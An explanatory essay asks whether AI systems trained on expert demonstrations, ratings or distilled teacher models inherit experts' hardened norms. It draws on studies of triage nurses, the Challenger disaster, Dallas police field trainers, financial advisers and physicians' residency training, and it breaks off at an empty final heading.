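# Do AI systems inherit hardened norms from the experts they learn from?

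## What is being asked, and how AI systems learn from experts

Companies train AI systems partly on the work of skilled people. The training data may be a hospital's records of what its nurses did, a lawyer's judgement of which of two draft briefs is better, or the answers of an older model that learned from both. A *demonstrator* is a person or model whose behaviour, ratings or outputs are used in training, and the *learner* is the system being trained.

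Companies pick experts to demonstrate tasks for AI systems because experts do the work well. But people who spend years near a hazard sometimes come to accept things that a newcomer or outsider would not, or that break the written rules. A *hardened norm* is a standard of acceptable conduct that has loosened through exposure, habit or selection, without good reason. Human trainees can pick up such norms from senior colleagues. Whether AI systems do too is a newer question, and the answer may depend on how developers train them.

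### The triage example

In an invented emergency department, a triage nurse gives each arriving patient a severity score from 0 to 10. The written protocol requires nurses to escalate any case that scores 5 or above, so that a doctor sees the patient straight away. Junior nurses follow the protocol, but senior nurses escalate only at 7 or above, so a patient who scores 6 has to wait if a senior nurse does the triage. The hospital then trains an AI system on the senior nurses' past decisions.

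Perhaps the seniors are right. They have seen thousands of patients who scored 5 or 6, and nearly all of them turned out to be fine. Every needless call takes a doctor away from someone sicker. The committee that wrote the protocol knew the department's patients less well and chose a cautious threshold. On this reading the gap is *calibration*, meaning the seniors know which alarms are false.

The gap may instead be a hardened norm, if the nurses have stopped noticing a risk. On a busy night a nurse lets a patient with a 6 wait and nothing happens, so it is easier to let the next one wait. The rare patient who gets worse does so hours later on another ward, and the triage nurses may never hear about it.

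A calibrated nurse and a hardened one can make the same decisions about the same patients, so nobody can tell which is which by watching them work or reading the records. To tell them apart, you need other information, such as what later happened to the patients who scored 5 and 6.

Danish hospitals have tested this latitude in practice. Their nurses use the National Early Warning Score, which converts a patient's vital signs into a score from 0 to 20 linked to an escalation protocol. In a variant designed in 2018, nurses may use clinical judgement to lower the score by up to 4 points or raise it by up to 6. Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues (2022), in *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*, summarise a randomised trial that compared the two systems in 90,964 patients. Deaths within 30 days were no more common overall where nurses could adjust the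 score, but they were more common among surgical patients. The overall result is consistent with calibration. The surgical result might mean that judgement on those wards had become too relaxed, but a result in one subgroup can also be chance, and nurses could raise scores as well as lower them.

Langkjaer and colleagues spent 180 hours observing 32 nurses. On a neurology ward where several patients had high scores, a nurse explained that the staff were used to acute cases and were "not nervous about patient deterioration". Nurses would say this whether they had learned which high scores are harmless or ought to be more nervous.

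A Swiss case looks more like a hardened norm. In *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients* (Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues, 2014), two triage experts reviewed the notes on patients aged 65 or more at a Basel hospital without seeing the triage nurses' decisions. The experts judged that the nurses had put 22.5% of the patients in too low an urgency category. The nurses then took a class on common pitfalls, but a year later the figure was 24%. Ignorance doesn't explain this well, because the nurses who took a test before the class already averaged 4.9 out of 6. They knew the protocol but skipped parts of it. Of 176 patients they placed in the middle category, only 28 had a full set of vital signs on record. Nurses rarely counted breaths, a mandatory step that takes a minute, although the odds of a correct decision were about four and a half times as high when they did. Grossmann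 and colleagues speculate that nurses knowingly depart from the protocol when the department is crowded, which would make workload as much to blame as habit.

This doesn't mean that senior nurses are generally laxer than junior ones. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* found no association between ambulance nurses' years of experience and their likelihood of assigning high urgency. *Risk factors for mis-triage between medical and surgical causes in emergency patients*, a study of people with abdominal pain, found that each additional year of a triage nurse's experience was associated with about 4% lower odds of a mistake. This result favours the calibration reading, at least for that hospital and complaint.

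Calibration is much of what a hospital wants an AI system to learn from its experts, without also learning their hardened norms. Training on the decisions alone can't separate the two, because both appear in the data as the same decisions. Even sound calibration may not suit another hospital. If the seniors wait until 7 because their department sees a lot of harmless chest pain, a system that uses their threshold at a hospital with older and sicker patients will leave people waiting who shouldn't be.

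### Three channels from expert to model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained in several stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that the resulting model can continue a text but does not follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. An expert's standards can enter the model at any of these stages, through three channels.

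The simplest channel is *imitation learning*, in which developers train a system to reproduce recorded behaviour. In its most basic form, behavioural cloning, the learner predicts the demonstrator's next action, such as whether a senior nurse escalated, given a patient's score and notes. Pre-training is imitation on a vast scale, and everyone who wrote the training documents is a demonstrator. Supervised fine-tuning, at the start of post-training, is a more deliberate kind of imitation, in which the model trains on requests paired with good answers.

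Professionals now produce such pairs for a living. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models in Excel. A reviewer checks each piece of work before it goes into OpenAI's systems. The bankers are instructed to follow industry norms on formatting, down to margin widths and italicized percentages. The italics are harmless, but a company that asks for a profession's conventions will also get the ones its members no longer notice, some of which may concern how much optimism is acceptable in a forecast.

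Experts can also teach without doing the task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually follows supervised fine-tuning, people rank several of the model's answers to the same request. A separate network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their rankings, and further training adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For example, a senior nurse reads two replies to a patient who would score 6, one advising him to come in now and the other to wait until morning, and she prefers the second. If enough of her colleagues agree, the reward model gives higher scores to advice to wait. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrow population of raters among the limitations of the 2022 pipeline by Ouyang and colleagues, so the worry about whose preferences a model learns is old.

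Ratings by specialists, or *expert annotation*, have become a large business. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI companies with experts and training data, was paying its experts about $2 million a day. By August, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) put the figure at more than $4 million a day, spread over 30,000 contractors. A typical task is grading a model's financial memo or legal brief against a rubric, which is a detailed list of criteria. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says recruiters offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and specialists in condensed matter physics $170. AI companies pay these rates for professional judgement, which people mostly acquire through long practice, and norms also take long practice to harden.

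The example closest to the triage nurses comes from medicine. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 model responses. They describe ideal behaviour and point out failures, and OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria. Physician-written rubrics cover, among other qualities, appropriate escalation, meaning the threshold at which a chatbot tells someone to seek care. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. OpenAI presents the criteria as a way to measure its models, but criteria that help researchers decide which version is better will shape the model even if they are never used in training.

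Physicians also compared the newest model's answers with answers written by other physicians. They rated the model's answers higher and found fewer missed warning signs in them. This is good evidence that the model meets the profession's standard, but weaker evidence that the standard itself is sound. A *shared shift* is a departure that most demonstrators have in common, and a panel drawn from the same profession may well share it.

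The third channel is *distillation*, where the demonstrator is itself a model. Developers train a student model on a teacher model's outputs, or on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next piece of text. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report from Meta, describes extensive distillation in a model small enough for a home computer. For the first 95% of pre-training, Muse Glimmer learned to match the probabilities of a larger model, Muse Spark. It trained on the actual text only in the last 5%. Meta then used supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of synthetic and human-written material. Next, the student wrote its own answers while the teacher provided target probabilities at every step. The final stage was reinforcement learning, with human feedback among its signals.

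So one current model uses all three channels, and the channels also overlap. Meta collected worked solutions from Muse Spark during training runs that included human feedback, and kept those that had earned a reward above a set level. Where the reward came from a model of human preferences, the raters' judgments helped determine which of the teacher's solutions were used to train the student. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar method, in which specialist models are trained by reinforcement learning, one of them on human preferences, and then distilled into a single generalist, so the raters' preferences reach the generalist indirectly.

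Meta's engineers tried to prevent one kind of unwanted inheritance by discarding any solution that revealed the teacher's identity, so that the student would not start behaving as if it were Muse Spark. A filter can find references to a name, but searching for words won't reveal a triage threshold that is two points too high.

### What a claim of transmission must show

Suppose the hospital's AI system leaves patients who score 6 in the waiting room. Tracing this to the senior nurses requires establishing three things.

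The demonstrators must depart from a *reference standard* against which their conduct can be compared. The standard can be a written rule, an outside panel, the views of the people affected or measured outcomes, and these need not agree. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 Swiss triage nurses rated the urgency of written cases. They got 59.6% right, rated 26.8% too low and rated 13.6% too high. Scattered mistakes in both directions are ordinary error, but the tendency to rate cases too low might be a shared shift, if the answer key is sound. Panels also deserve some suspicion. The two experts in Basel agreed with each other on 89% of cases, but both belonged to the department whose nurses they were judging.

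The departure must also be present in the training data, and it may not be. A reviewer may correct the seniors' decisions before training begins, as the reviewers of the bankers' spreadsheets could, although a reviewer from the same trade may see nothing to correct. Records can also be incomplete. In the second round of the Basel study, 108 of 511 patients had no urgency level on file, and a system trained on those files would learn nothing from how the nurses handled those patients.

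Last, the learner must behave differently from one trained in the same way but with other demonstrators. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a model's laxity came from its demonstrators. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, on 60 scenarios in 16 variants each. Three physicians had set the right level of urgency using medical societies' guidelines, and the tool's advice was less urgent than that in more than half of the emergencies. The test doesn't show whether the tool learned complacency from doctors, because the same failure could come from the general text of pre-training, from raters who like reassuring answers, or from misjudgement of hard cases.

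*Pass-through* puts a number on transmission. It is the share of a demonstrator's departure from the reference standard that reappears in the learner. For the triage example:

pass-through = (learner's threshold − protocol's threshold) ÷ (seniors' threshold − protocol's threshold)

If the AI system escalates at 6.5, its departure is 1.5 points against the seniors' 2, and the pass-through is 0.75. (Real decisions are noisy, so the threshold here means the score at which a nurse or a system escalates half the time.) Suppose the hospital trains a second system, identical except that its demonstrators are nurses who follow the protocol, and it escalates at 5.5. Then half a point of the first system's departure did not come from the seniors. Subtracting it leaves 1 point out of 2, a pass-through of 0.5, and only this corrected figure supports a claim about transmission. A value of 0 means that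 the system inherited none of the seniors' departure, and a value above 1 means that it exaggerated the departure. High pass-through is desirable if the seniors were calibrated.

The subtraction is only as reliable as the measurements of the two thresholds. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the ChatGPT Health test and found that its headline failure rate, 51.6% of emergencies, came from four vignettes with 16 variants each. They gave six other models the basic version of each vignette. In the original multiple-choice format, the models rated the case too low 17% of the time. When the models answered in free text, the rate was 50%. In every one of those failures the model advised being seen the same day, which the graders had filed under "within 24 to 48 hours" because the only more urgent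 option was going to the emergency department now. When the case was reworded as a patient's message and the models were asked for a single letter, the rate was 21%. A change of answer format can therefore look like a change of threshold, so the hospital would have to give both of its systems the same cases in the same format before subtracting one result from the other.

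## How experienced practitioners come to tolerate more

Suppose the senior triage nurses have hardened, and their threshold rose from 5 to 7 for no good reason. Several processes could have caused this. Psychologists have studied three of them (repetition, changing base rates and small steps) in experiments, mostly on students and online volunteers who judged short descriptions or pictures and whose answers had no consequences. Evidence about conduct at work comes from accident histories and interviews, which are more relevant but show causes much less clearly.

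### Repeated exposure

People judge a misdeed less harshly when they have already read an identical description of it. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports this result from seven experiments, in which 3,301 participants rated business misconduct, the sharing of fake news and various everyday wrongs. Repetition also weakened participants' negative emotional reactions to the descriptions, and those with weaker reactions judged the acts less harshly. When Effron told participants to rely on reason and not emotion, the effect disappeared.

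In *Misinformation and Morality*, Effron and Raj (2019) obtained an earlier version of this finding with fake news. Other researchers (Orchinik, Bhui and Rand, 2025) replicated that version in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*.

The effect is small, though. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron tested it outside the laboratory by texting headlines about corporate wrongdoing to 607 people over 15 days. On day 16, the participants rated how unethical the behavior was in eight of those headlines and eight new ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The repeated wrongdoings averaged 79.40 and the new ones 80.85, a gap about half the size of the one Effron had found in the laboratory with similar headlines.

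Each further exposure also mattered less than the one before. The model that Pillai and colleagues fitted to their data was:

change in rating = −0.80 × ln(number of views)

A second view of a headline lowers the rating by about 0.55 points, and 16 views, the most in the study, lower it by 2.2. A nurse might watch colleagues skip the same check a thousand times. If the curve held that far beyond the data, the total drop would be only 5.5 points out of 100. Repetition alone seems too weak to make a serious violation acceptable, although a few points could matter in a borderline case. But rereading a headline is a poor model of a nurse's job, because she sees different patients each time, takes part in what happens, and may suffer for objecting.

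Other people's reactions also seem to matter. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, showed participants that each repeated transgression had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled the participants' feelings, but it no longer softened their moral judgements. In an experiment with 807 people, described in the paper's supplement, repetition did soften judgements even when participants imagined that their ratings would appear on social media. If the effect of seeing others' condemnation carries over to hospitals, a shortcut that colleagues openly condemn should seem wrong for longer than one that nobody mentions.

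### Changing base rates

How often people meet something can change what they count as an instance of it. In one experiment (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical. For half of the students, that share then fell to about 4%, and they began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had approved earlier, such as giving people a plant that causes itching and presenting it as a remedy for itching. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* found that people also widened their categories when threatening faces, or blue dots among purple ones, became rarer. In the dot experiments, this happened even when the researchers warned people, told them to be consistent and offered them money for being consistent.

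These students became stricter, which is the opposite of hardening. If the effect also works in reverse, people who see violations every day should stop counting the milder ones. Levari and colleagues tested this reverse effect once, with 22 students judging the colour of dots. As the share of dots from the blue half of the spectrum rose from 6% to 50%, the students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. None of the seven experiments made unethical proposals more common, so the dot result is this work's only support for the idea that daily contact with violations narrows a professional's concept of a violation.

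It may also depend on whether people learn the right answers, which Levari's participants did not. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists, to pick out blasts, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Partway through, the share of blasts dropped from 50% to 20%. To separate a change of standard from a change of skill, Lyu and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

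criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real blasts that a person calls blasts, the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cells they call blasts, and z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A person with a higher criterion is more reluctant to call a cell a blast, whatever their skill. The professionals had better sensitivity. But when the experimenters told people after each image whether they had been right, both groups' criterion rose as blasts became rarer, though less among the professionals. Experience reading blood smears did not prevent the shift, which occurred both in people who read more than 1,000 a year and in those who read fewer than 500. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion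 images, found the same pattern.

So when people get feedback, rarity makes them slower to raise the alarm, whereas Levari's students became quicker. The feedback result seems to fit the triage nurses better, for whom the rare event is a patient with a 6 who gets dangerously worse. The nurses don't need feedback after every patient to become slower. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which simply knowing that a target was rare made people reluctant to report it. Some of that reluctance is well calibrated, but it becomes a hardened norm when the nurses stop giving weight to how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary call.

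### Small steps

A standard can also slip because nobody compares today's conduct with the original rule. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) had volunteers check other people's estimates of the money in jars of pennies. The volunteers accepted inflated estimates more often when the inflation grew gradually over many rounds than when it happened in one jump. Gino and Bazerman concluded that this was at least partly because the volunteers didn't notice the gradual change. Someone who compares each estimate with the last one sees only a small difference.

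This is the best-known experiment on gradual erosion, but I would put more weight on it if it were independently replicated. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in four of her later papers. She denies misconduct, and the penny-jar paper was not one of the four.

The watchdogs were also judging strangers, while a triage nurse mostly judges herself and her colleagues. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* examines people's own conduct and reports that making excuses after a first unethical act may lead some people to repeat it and go further. This applied mainly to people for whom being moral is less central to their self-image.

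### Normalisation of deviance

The most famous account of slipping standards at work is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for the way standards had slipped in the years before the launch.

Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for the gas to damage them. In 1981 engineers found that it had eroded one. They studied the damage and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and the shuttle flew again without an accident. Engineers now treated some erosion as normal, so they compared the next damaged seal with previous ones instead of the original design. Each safe return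 made the new baseline look better founded. By the night before Challenger's last launch, when engineers warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working, they had to prove that it was unsafe to fly.

*Out of this world* (Al-Gholmy, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a commentary for surgeons, blames launch schedule pressure for NASA's decision to set aside the engineers' concerns. In Vaughan's more uncomfortable account, engineers and managers mostly followed the agency's procedures, recorded the problem and argued at every review that the risk was acceptable.

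A lack of accidents doesn't show that a practice is safe. Twenty-four shuttle missions had returned before Challenger's last. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, a run of 24 safe flights would still happen more than a third of the time. Nurses are falsely reassured in the same way. If 1 in 100 patients who score 6 gets dangerously worse, a nurse who lets 50 of them wait has a 60% chance of seeing no patient get dangerously worse.

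John Banja, a medical ethicist, applied the idea to hospitals in *The Normalization of Deviance in Healthcare Delivery* (2010). He argued that serious departures from standards can persist there for years and that staff can stop seeing them as wrong. These departures usually result from pressure to perform and rarely from malice. Al-Gholmy and colleagues give surgical examples, such as teams that treat the safety checklist as a box-ticking exercise. They also mention that staff have come to accept patients on trolleys in emergency department corridors.

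These accounts are persuasive, but we can't tell from them how often loosening a standard leads to harm, because the people who wrote them started with a disaster or a bad practice and worked backwards. Few people write about organisations that relaxed a pointless rule without harm.

Interviews avoid part of this problem because researchers can ask about ordinary work. For *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* (2022), Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues conducted 165 interviews with staff at three hospitals in two countries. One senior leader described a clinician who had found the process for obtaining blood for transfusion looser than in his previous hospitals when he arrived. The clinician told the leader that after a while "you just accept" that this is how it works. Another staff member complained to a nursing team leader about a doctor's behaviour, and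 the team leader replied, "that's just Dr Blah Blah, he does that".

So hospital staff recognise the process in their own workplaces. But the evidence is volunteers' recollections, the transfusion story is second-hand, and the interviews can't show whether the looser process was more dangerous. The clinician's previous hospitals may have been too strict.

### Physicians watching pain

In *Physicians down-regulate their pain empathy response*, Decety, Yang and Cheng (2010) recorded electrical brain activity from the scalps of physicians and non-physicians as they looked at pictures of a needle pricking a body part or a cotton bud touching it. The non-physicians' responses to the two kinds of picture diverged after about a tenth of a second, but the physicians showed no such early difference.

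The recordings don't show whether the physicians' values had hardened. A physician whose brain reacts less to a needle may still think that patients deserve prompt pain relief, and may be quicker to provide it. The experiment did not measure how anyone treated a patient. Physicians may also react less because they associate needles with treatment.

The experiment did not follow anyone over time either. Practice may have dulled the physicians' response, but medicine may also attract people who were never much bothered by needles, and those who are very bothered may leave.

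### Who becomes senior

Any group of experts can become more tolerant even if no individual member does, because the less tolerant members may leave, and the seniors are the people who stayed.

Suppose 100 new nurses join the invented department, half of whom escalate at 5 and half at 7, and none of them ever changes their threshold. The strict nurses, who escalate at 5, find the place upsetting, and 15% of them leave each year, compared with 5% of the lenient ones. After ten years, about 10 strict nurses and 30 lenient ones remain, and the average threshold has risen from 6 to 6.5. A hospital that trains an AI system on its most experienced staff will therefore train it mostly on lenient nurses.

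Nikolic (2026), in *Adverse Moral Selection*, develops this into a theory of the clinical workforce. Clinicians who feel answerable for what happens to a patient remain distressed after bad outcomes, even those they did not cause. As the distress builds up, some of them leave and others go numb. Colleagues who feel little stay on, become senior and set the local norms, including what counts as a violation. On this theory, resilience training could make things worse if it keeps conscientious people in their jobs without changing the conditions that upset them, since they may go numb.

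Nikolic acknowledges having no data on whether any of this happens. There is earlier evidence that distress is common after things go wrong, and that distressed clinicians are more likely to leave or intend to leave. But the claims about which team members carry the distress and about the resulting drift are conjecture. Nikolic proposes testing the theory by following clinicians for two or three years. The theory predicts two patterns that ordinary turnover would not produce. Clinicians with the most distress at the start should leave more often, and average moral sensitivity within a unit should fall as its staff become more senior, even after adjusting for factors such as workload and specialty.

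Selection can also favor more careful practitioners. Nikolic points out that medicine recruits people with a sense of vocation, and that good leaders can turn one person's worry into a change everyone makes. Careless staff may be more likely to lose their jobs, which could partly explain the finding that more experienced triage nurses made fewer mistakes with abdominal pain.

### When tolerance is justified

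Much of what looks like hardening has an innocent explanation. Decety and colleagues suggested that a muted reaction to pain leaves physicians with more attention for helping the patient. Effron's work gives this some indirect support. If judging by reason removes the repetition effect, a clinician can stop feeling angry about a shortcut and still condemn it for what it does to patients.

Nikolic considers a similar objection, that clinicians who stay untroubled may just be well adjusted. Nikolic replies that calm may be good for the clinician, but a profession that loses the people who feel answerable to patients is failing at its purpose. I don't think this settles the matter, because it assumes that people who suffer less also feel less responsible, and a surgeon can take full responsibility for a death and still sleep that night.

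Daniel Gilbert, one of Levari's co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that a moving threshold sometimes makes perfect sense. He gave the example of an emergency room doctor, who can reasonably have someone with a broken arm wait while the room is full of gunshot victims, but should see the same patient right away on a quiet day.

The reasons Banja lists for why clinicians break rules include thinking that a rule is stupid and inefficient, or that breaking it is good for the patient. Sometimes they are right, as the triage seniors may be. But a hardened nurse would sincerely give the same reasons.

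It helps if the nurses are open about tolerating more. Seniors who think a threshold of 5 is too cautious can take their cases to the committee that wrote the protocol and ask for a higher one. But NASA's engineers also put their reasons for accepting eroded seals in writing, and reviewers repeatedly agreed with them.

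## What trainees absorb from senior colleagues

Suppose a junior nurse joins the invented emergency department, works for a year beside a senior who escalates at 7, and ends up escalating at 7 herself. She may have copied the senior, but she may also have arrived lenient and picked a mentor who suited her, or both nurses may have learned the same lesson from the same patients. Researchers can separate these explanations only where newcomers don't choose whom they learn from. The best cases come from police departments and company mergers. Much more has been written about what trainees pick up from seniors in medicine, but most of that evidence comes from surveys and interviews.

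### Forceful trainers in Dallas

*The Effect of Field Training Officers on Police Use of Force*, by Adger, Ross and Sloan, follows Dallas Police Department recruits after they leave the academy. Each recruit first spends six months on patrol with experienced officers, called field training officers. Commanders send recruits to one of seven divisions according to staffing needs, and told the researchers that they then pair recruits with trainers without looking at the recruits' backgrounds or academy results. The pairing was therefore close to random, and the records fit this account, since a recruit's sex, race, age, education and earlier police work did not predict how forceful the first trainer would be.

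The version published in the American Economic Review covers 521 recruits and about 1.2 million emergency calls. Force here means anything from a takedown or a joint lock to a Taser or a pointed gun, but not handcuffing someone who complies. It occurred on about 1.2 of every 1,000 calls the recruits answered.

The researchers scored each trainer on how often their calls had ended in force before the recruit joined them. They adjusted for the neighbourhood, the type and urgency of the call, the number of officers present and the time, so that a trainer who worked dangerous streets would not look aggressive for that reason alone. A trainer with few calls on record could still score high by chance, so the researchers pulled the less certain scores towards the average.

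In a draft of their study, Adger and colleagues (2023) found that police trainers differed widely in how often they used force. One standard deviation, a typical gap between a trainer and the average, was 138% of the average rate. Recruits whose first trainer was one standard deviation more forceful later used force 12% more often. Northeastern University's *Police recruits learn a lot from their field training officers* gives the published range for this increase as 14% to 18%.

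The draft's figures give a pass-through of:

12% ÷ 138% ≈ 0.09

In the appendix to the published version, Adger and colleagues give a more direct estimate by relating recruits' rates of force to their trainers' without converting either to standard deviations. The coefficient is 0.107 after adjusting for the kind of call and about 0.14 without that adjustment. If one trainer uses force on 10 more calls per 1,000 than another, that trainer's recruit will later use it on 1.1 to 1.4 more calls per 1,000.

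The pass-through of 0.1 needs no baseline subtracted from it, because the study already compares recruits who had different trainers. But the baseline in that comparison is the average Dallas trainer, who may use too much force. The figure therefore applies only to differences between trainers. Recruits could absorb a habit that all the trainers share far more completely, and comparing recruits with one another wouldn't reveal it, because all of them would have been exposed to it.

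The result looks fairly solid statistically. For the draft, the researchers randomly reassigned recruits to other eligible trainers 1,000 times. With every adjustment included, 80 of those reassignments produced a result at least as extreme as the real one, more than the 50 usually allowed. The published version has more recruits, and its fully adjusted coefficient is about 2.6 times its standard error.

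#### The first trainer

Recruits spend seven weeks with each of three trainers, then return to the first for a final three-week evaluation. When Adger and colleagues analyzed all three trainers together, only the first trainer's record predicted the recruit's later use of force. The estimates for the second and third were close to zero.

One explanation is first impressions, since a recruit in the first phase mostly watches and has no patrol experience to compare with what the trainer does. But the first trainer also spends the most time with the recruit and conducts the final evaluation, so the recruit has more reason to please this trainer than the other two. The Dallas arrangement makes it impossible to tell which explanation matters more.

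The influence lasted well beyond the evaluation. In the draft, it lasted about two and a half years after training and then seemed to fade, although the later estimates rest on few recruits. Northeastern University reports that in the published study it lasted to the end of the data. Departures don't explain the persistence, because recruits with forceful trainers were no more likely to be among the 67 who had left by the two-year mark. Officers can expect promotion after about three years, and some then become trainers, so they could pass the habit on to new recruits.

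#### What the recruits learned

Adger and colleagues interpret the effect as a lower threshold for using force, and they tested six other explanations. Forceful trainers also make more arrests, so their recruits might have learned to police more actively. But the effect grew when the researchers adjusted for trainers' arrest rates. It also remained after they adjusted for trainers' age, sex and race. It did not depend on recruits continuing to ride with their old trainers, since excluding the calls they answered together changed little.

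Recruits might also have learned to report force more fully, which would make them look more violent in the records. But trainers who used more force did not write longer incident reports, and the result was similar for incidents with a Taser, spray or firearm, which are hard to leave out of a report. This last check is limited because the type of force was missing for 70% of incidents. Later partners might also explain a little of the effect. It shrank by about a quarter when the researchers adjusted for the force rate and background of the officer each recruit rode with most after training. Some of that quarter may still be due to the trainer, since a forceful trainer may influence whom a recruit chooses to ride with.

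In the remaining test, the most surprising result was that the trainer's influence was no weaker among recruits who had not been at a call that ended in force during their training. Only 98 of the draft's 411 recruits had been at one. The others must have picked up the threshold for using force in some other way, perhaps from how a trainer approached people or talked about them afterwards. According to Northeastern University, Ross met 30-year veterans who could still recite their trainer's one-liners. In *Socialization of Police Violence*, a thesis drawing on fieldwork in three American police departments, Rizer (2025) also describes trainers as key transmitters of norms and finds that what they convey often diverges from official policy.

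This doesn't prove that the forceful trainers had hardened, because they may have judged danger better than their colleagues. The researchers could not say which individual uses of force were justified. But the arrest records in the draft count against the idea that forceful trainers had better judgment. Their recruits made more arrests for minor offences and more that prosecutors declined to pursue, but no more arrests for serious crimes. If these recruits were better at spotting dangerous people, more of their arrests should have led to charges.

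Adger and colleagues calculate that replacing the most forceful tenth of trainers with trainers like the least forceful tenth would cut the department's use of force by only about 5%. But the change would cost very little, and they note that the few studies of classroom training have found little or no lasting effect on officers' behavior.

### When colleagues affect each other without teaching

Officers can also influence one another without passing on any standard. Holz, Rivera and Ba (2023), in *Peer Effects in Police Use of Force*, studied what Chicago officers did after someone from their academy class was injured on duty. A lottery had determined who entered the academy together, and they looked only at classmates working in different districts, who did not face the same local dangers.

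In the week after a classmate's injury, officers were 7% more likely to use force and 10% more likely to injure a civilian. They also drew more complaints about improper searches, false arrests and failing to help victims. The increase was gone two weeks after the injury. Holz and colleagues attribute it to emotion, because the officers were not copying their classmates' use of force and did not become noticeably safer, as they might have if the injury had taught them about risk. The reaction was weaker among more experienced officers.

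The difference in duration supports the claim that the Dallas recruits learned something, since an emotional reaction to a trainer should not last two years. But the Chicago study is poor evidence that officers never learn from their peers, because classmates in other districts rarely see each other work, whereas a recruit shares a car with a trainer for weeks.

### Financial advisers after a merger

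*Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018), by Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham, found that American financial advisers seem to learn misconduct from their peers. The researchers combined advisers' employment histories with their misconduct records, such as customer complaints that ended in a substantial settlement. A cluster of misconduct in one office is weak evidence of learning, because dishonest advisers may seek out dishonest firms. The researchers therefore looked at mergers, which give advisers new colleagues they did not choose. They compared branches of the same merging firms, so that a change in company policy would affect both sides of the comparison.

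Advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if the merger brought them a colleague with a history of it. On average, each case led to another 0.59 cases among co-workers. That figure is the total effect on everyone in the office, not a pass-through to one person, whereas the Dallas coefficient concerns a single recruit. The effect was stronger between demographically similar advisers, which suggests that people copy more readily from those they identify with.

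Misconduct is a clearer violation than a high rate of force, so the adviser study is better evidence that bad conduct in particular can spread. It is weaker evidence about standards, because an adviser may learn from a new colleague that cheating is acceptable, how to cheat, or that the firm rarely catches anyone. The last two would increase misconduct even if every adviser in the office still thought it was wrong.

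### Doctors and the places that trained them

American doctors spend several years as residents, treating patients under the supervision of senior doctors, before they practise independently. Some regions spend much more per patient than others, with more tests, specialists and days in hospital. In *Spending Patterns in Region of Residency Training*, Chen, Petterson and colleagues (2014) asked whether doctors keep the spending habits of the region where they trained. They examined the bills that 2,851 family doctors and internists generated in 2011 for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

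Chen and colleagues found that doctors who had trained in high-spending regions cost 7% more per patient than those who had trained in low-spending ones, after adjusting for the patients and for where the doctors now worked. The gap was 29% among doctors in their first seven years of practice, but there was no significant difference among those who had practiced for 16 to 19 years.

The study uses data from one year and compares young doctors with older ones instead of following the same people, so it can't establish that the influence of training wears off within 16 years. The older group may also have started out 29% apart and slowly adapted to their new colleagues, or training in the early 1990s may have had a weaker effect. Residents also have some say in where they train, so a doctor who likes ordering tests may prefer a hospital that orders many. These are good reasons to trust the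 Dallas result more, although a doctor's residency is much longer than a recruit's field training.

High spending isn't necessarily a hardened norm, since some of the extra tests may help. *The Association Between Residency Training and Internists' Ability to Practice Conservatively* (Sirovich, Lipner and colleagues, 2014) compared doctors' decisions with the answers to a national certification exam, which is a better standard than spending. Doctors who had trained where medicine was less intensive were better at recognising when to hold back, and they could still choose aggressive treatment when a patient needed it. So residents in high-spending places seem to learn less about when to leave patients alone, which is hard to explain as a sound adaptation to local conditions.

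### The hidden curriculum

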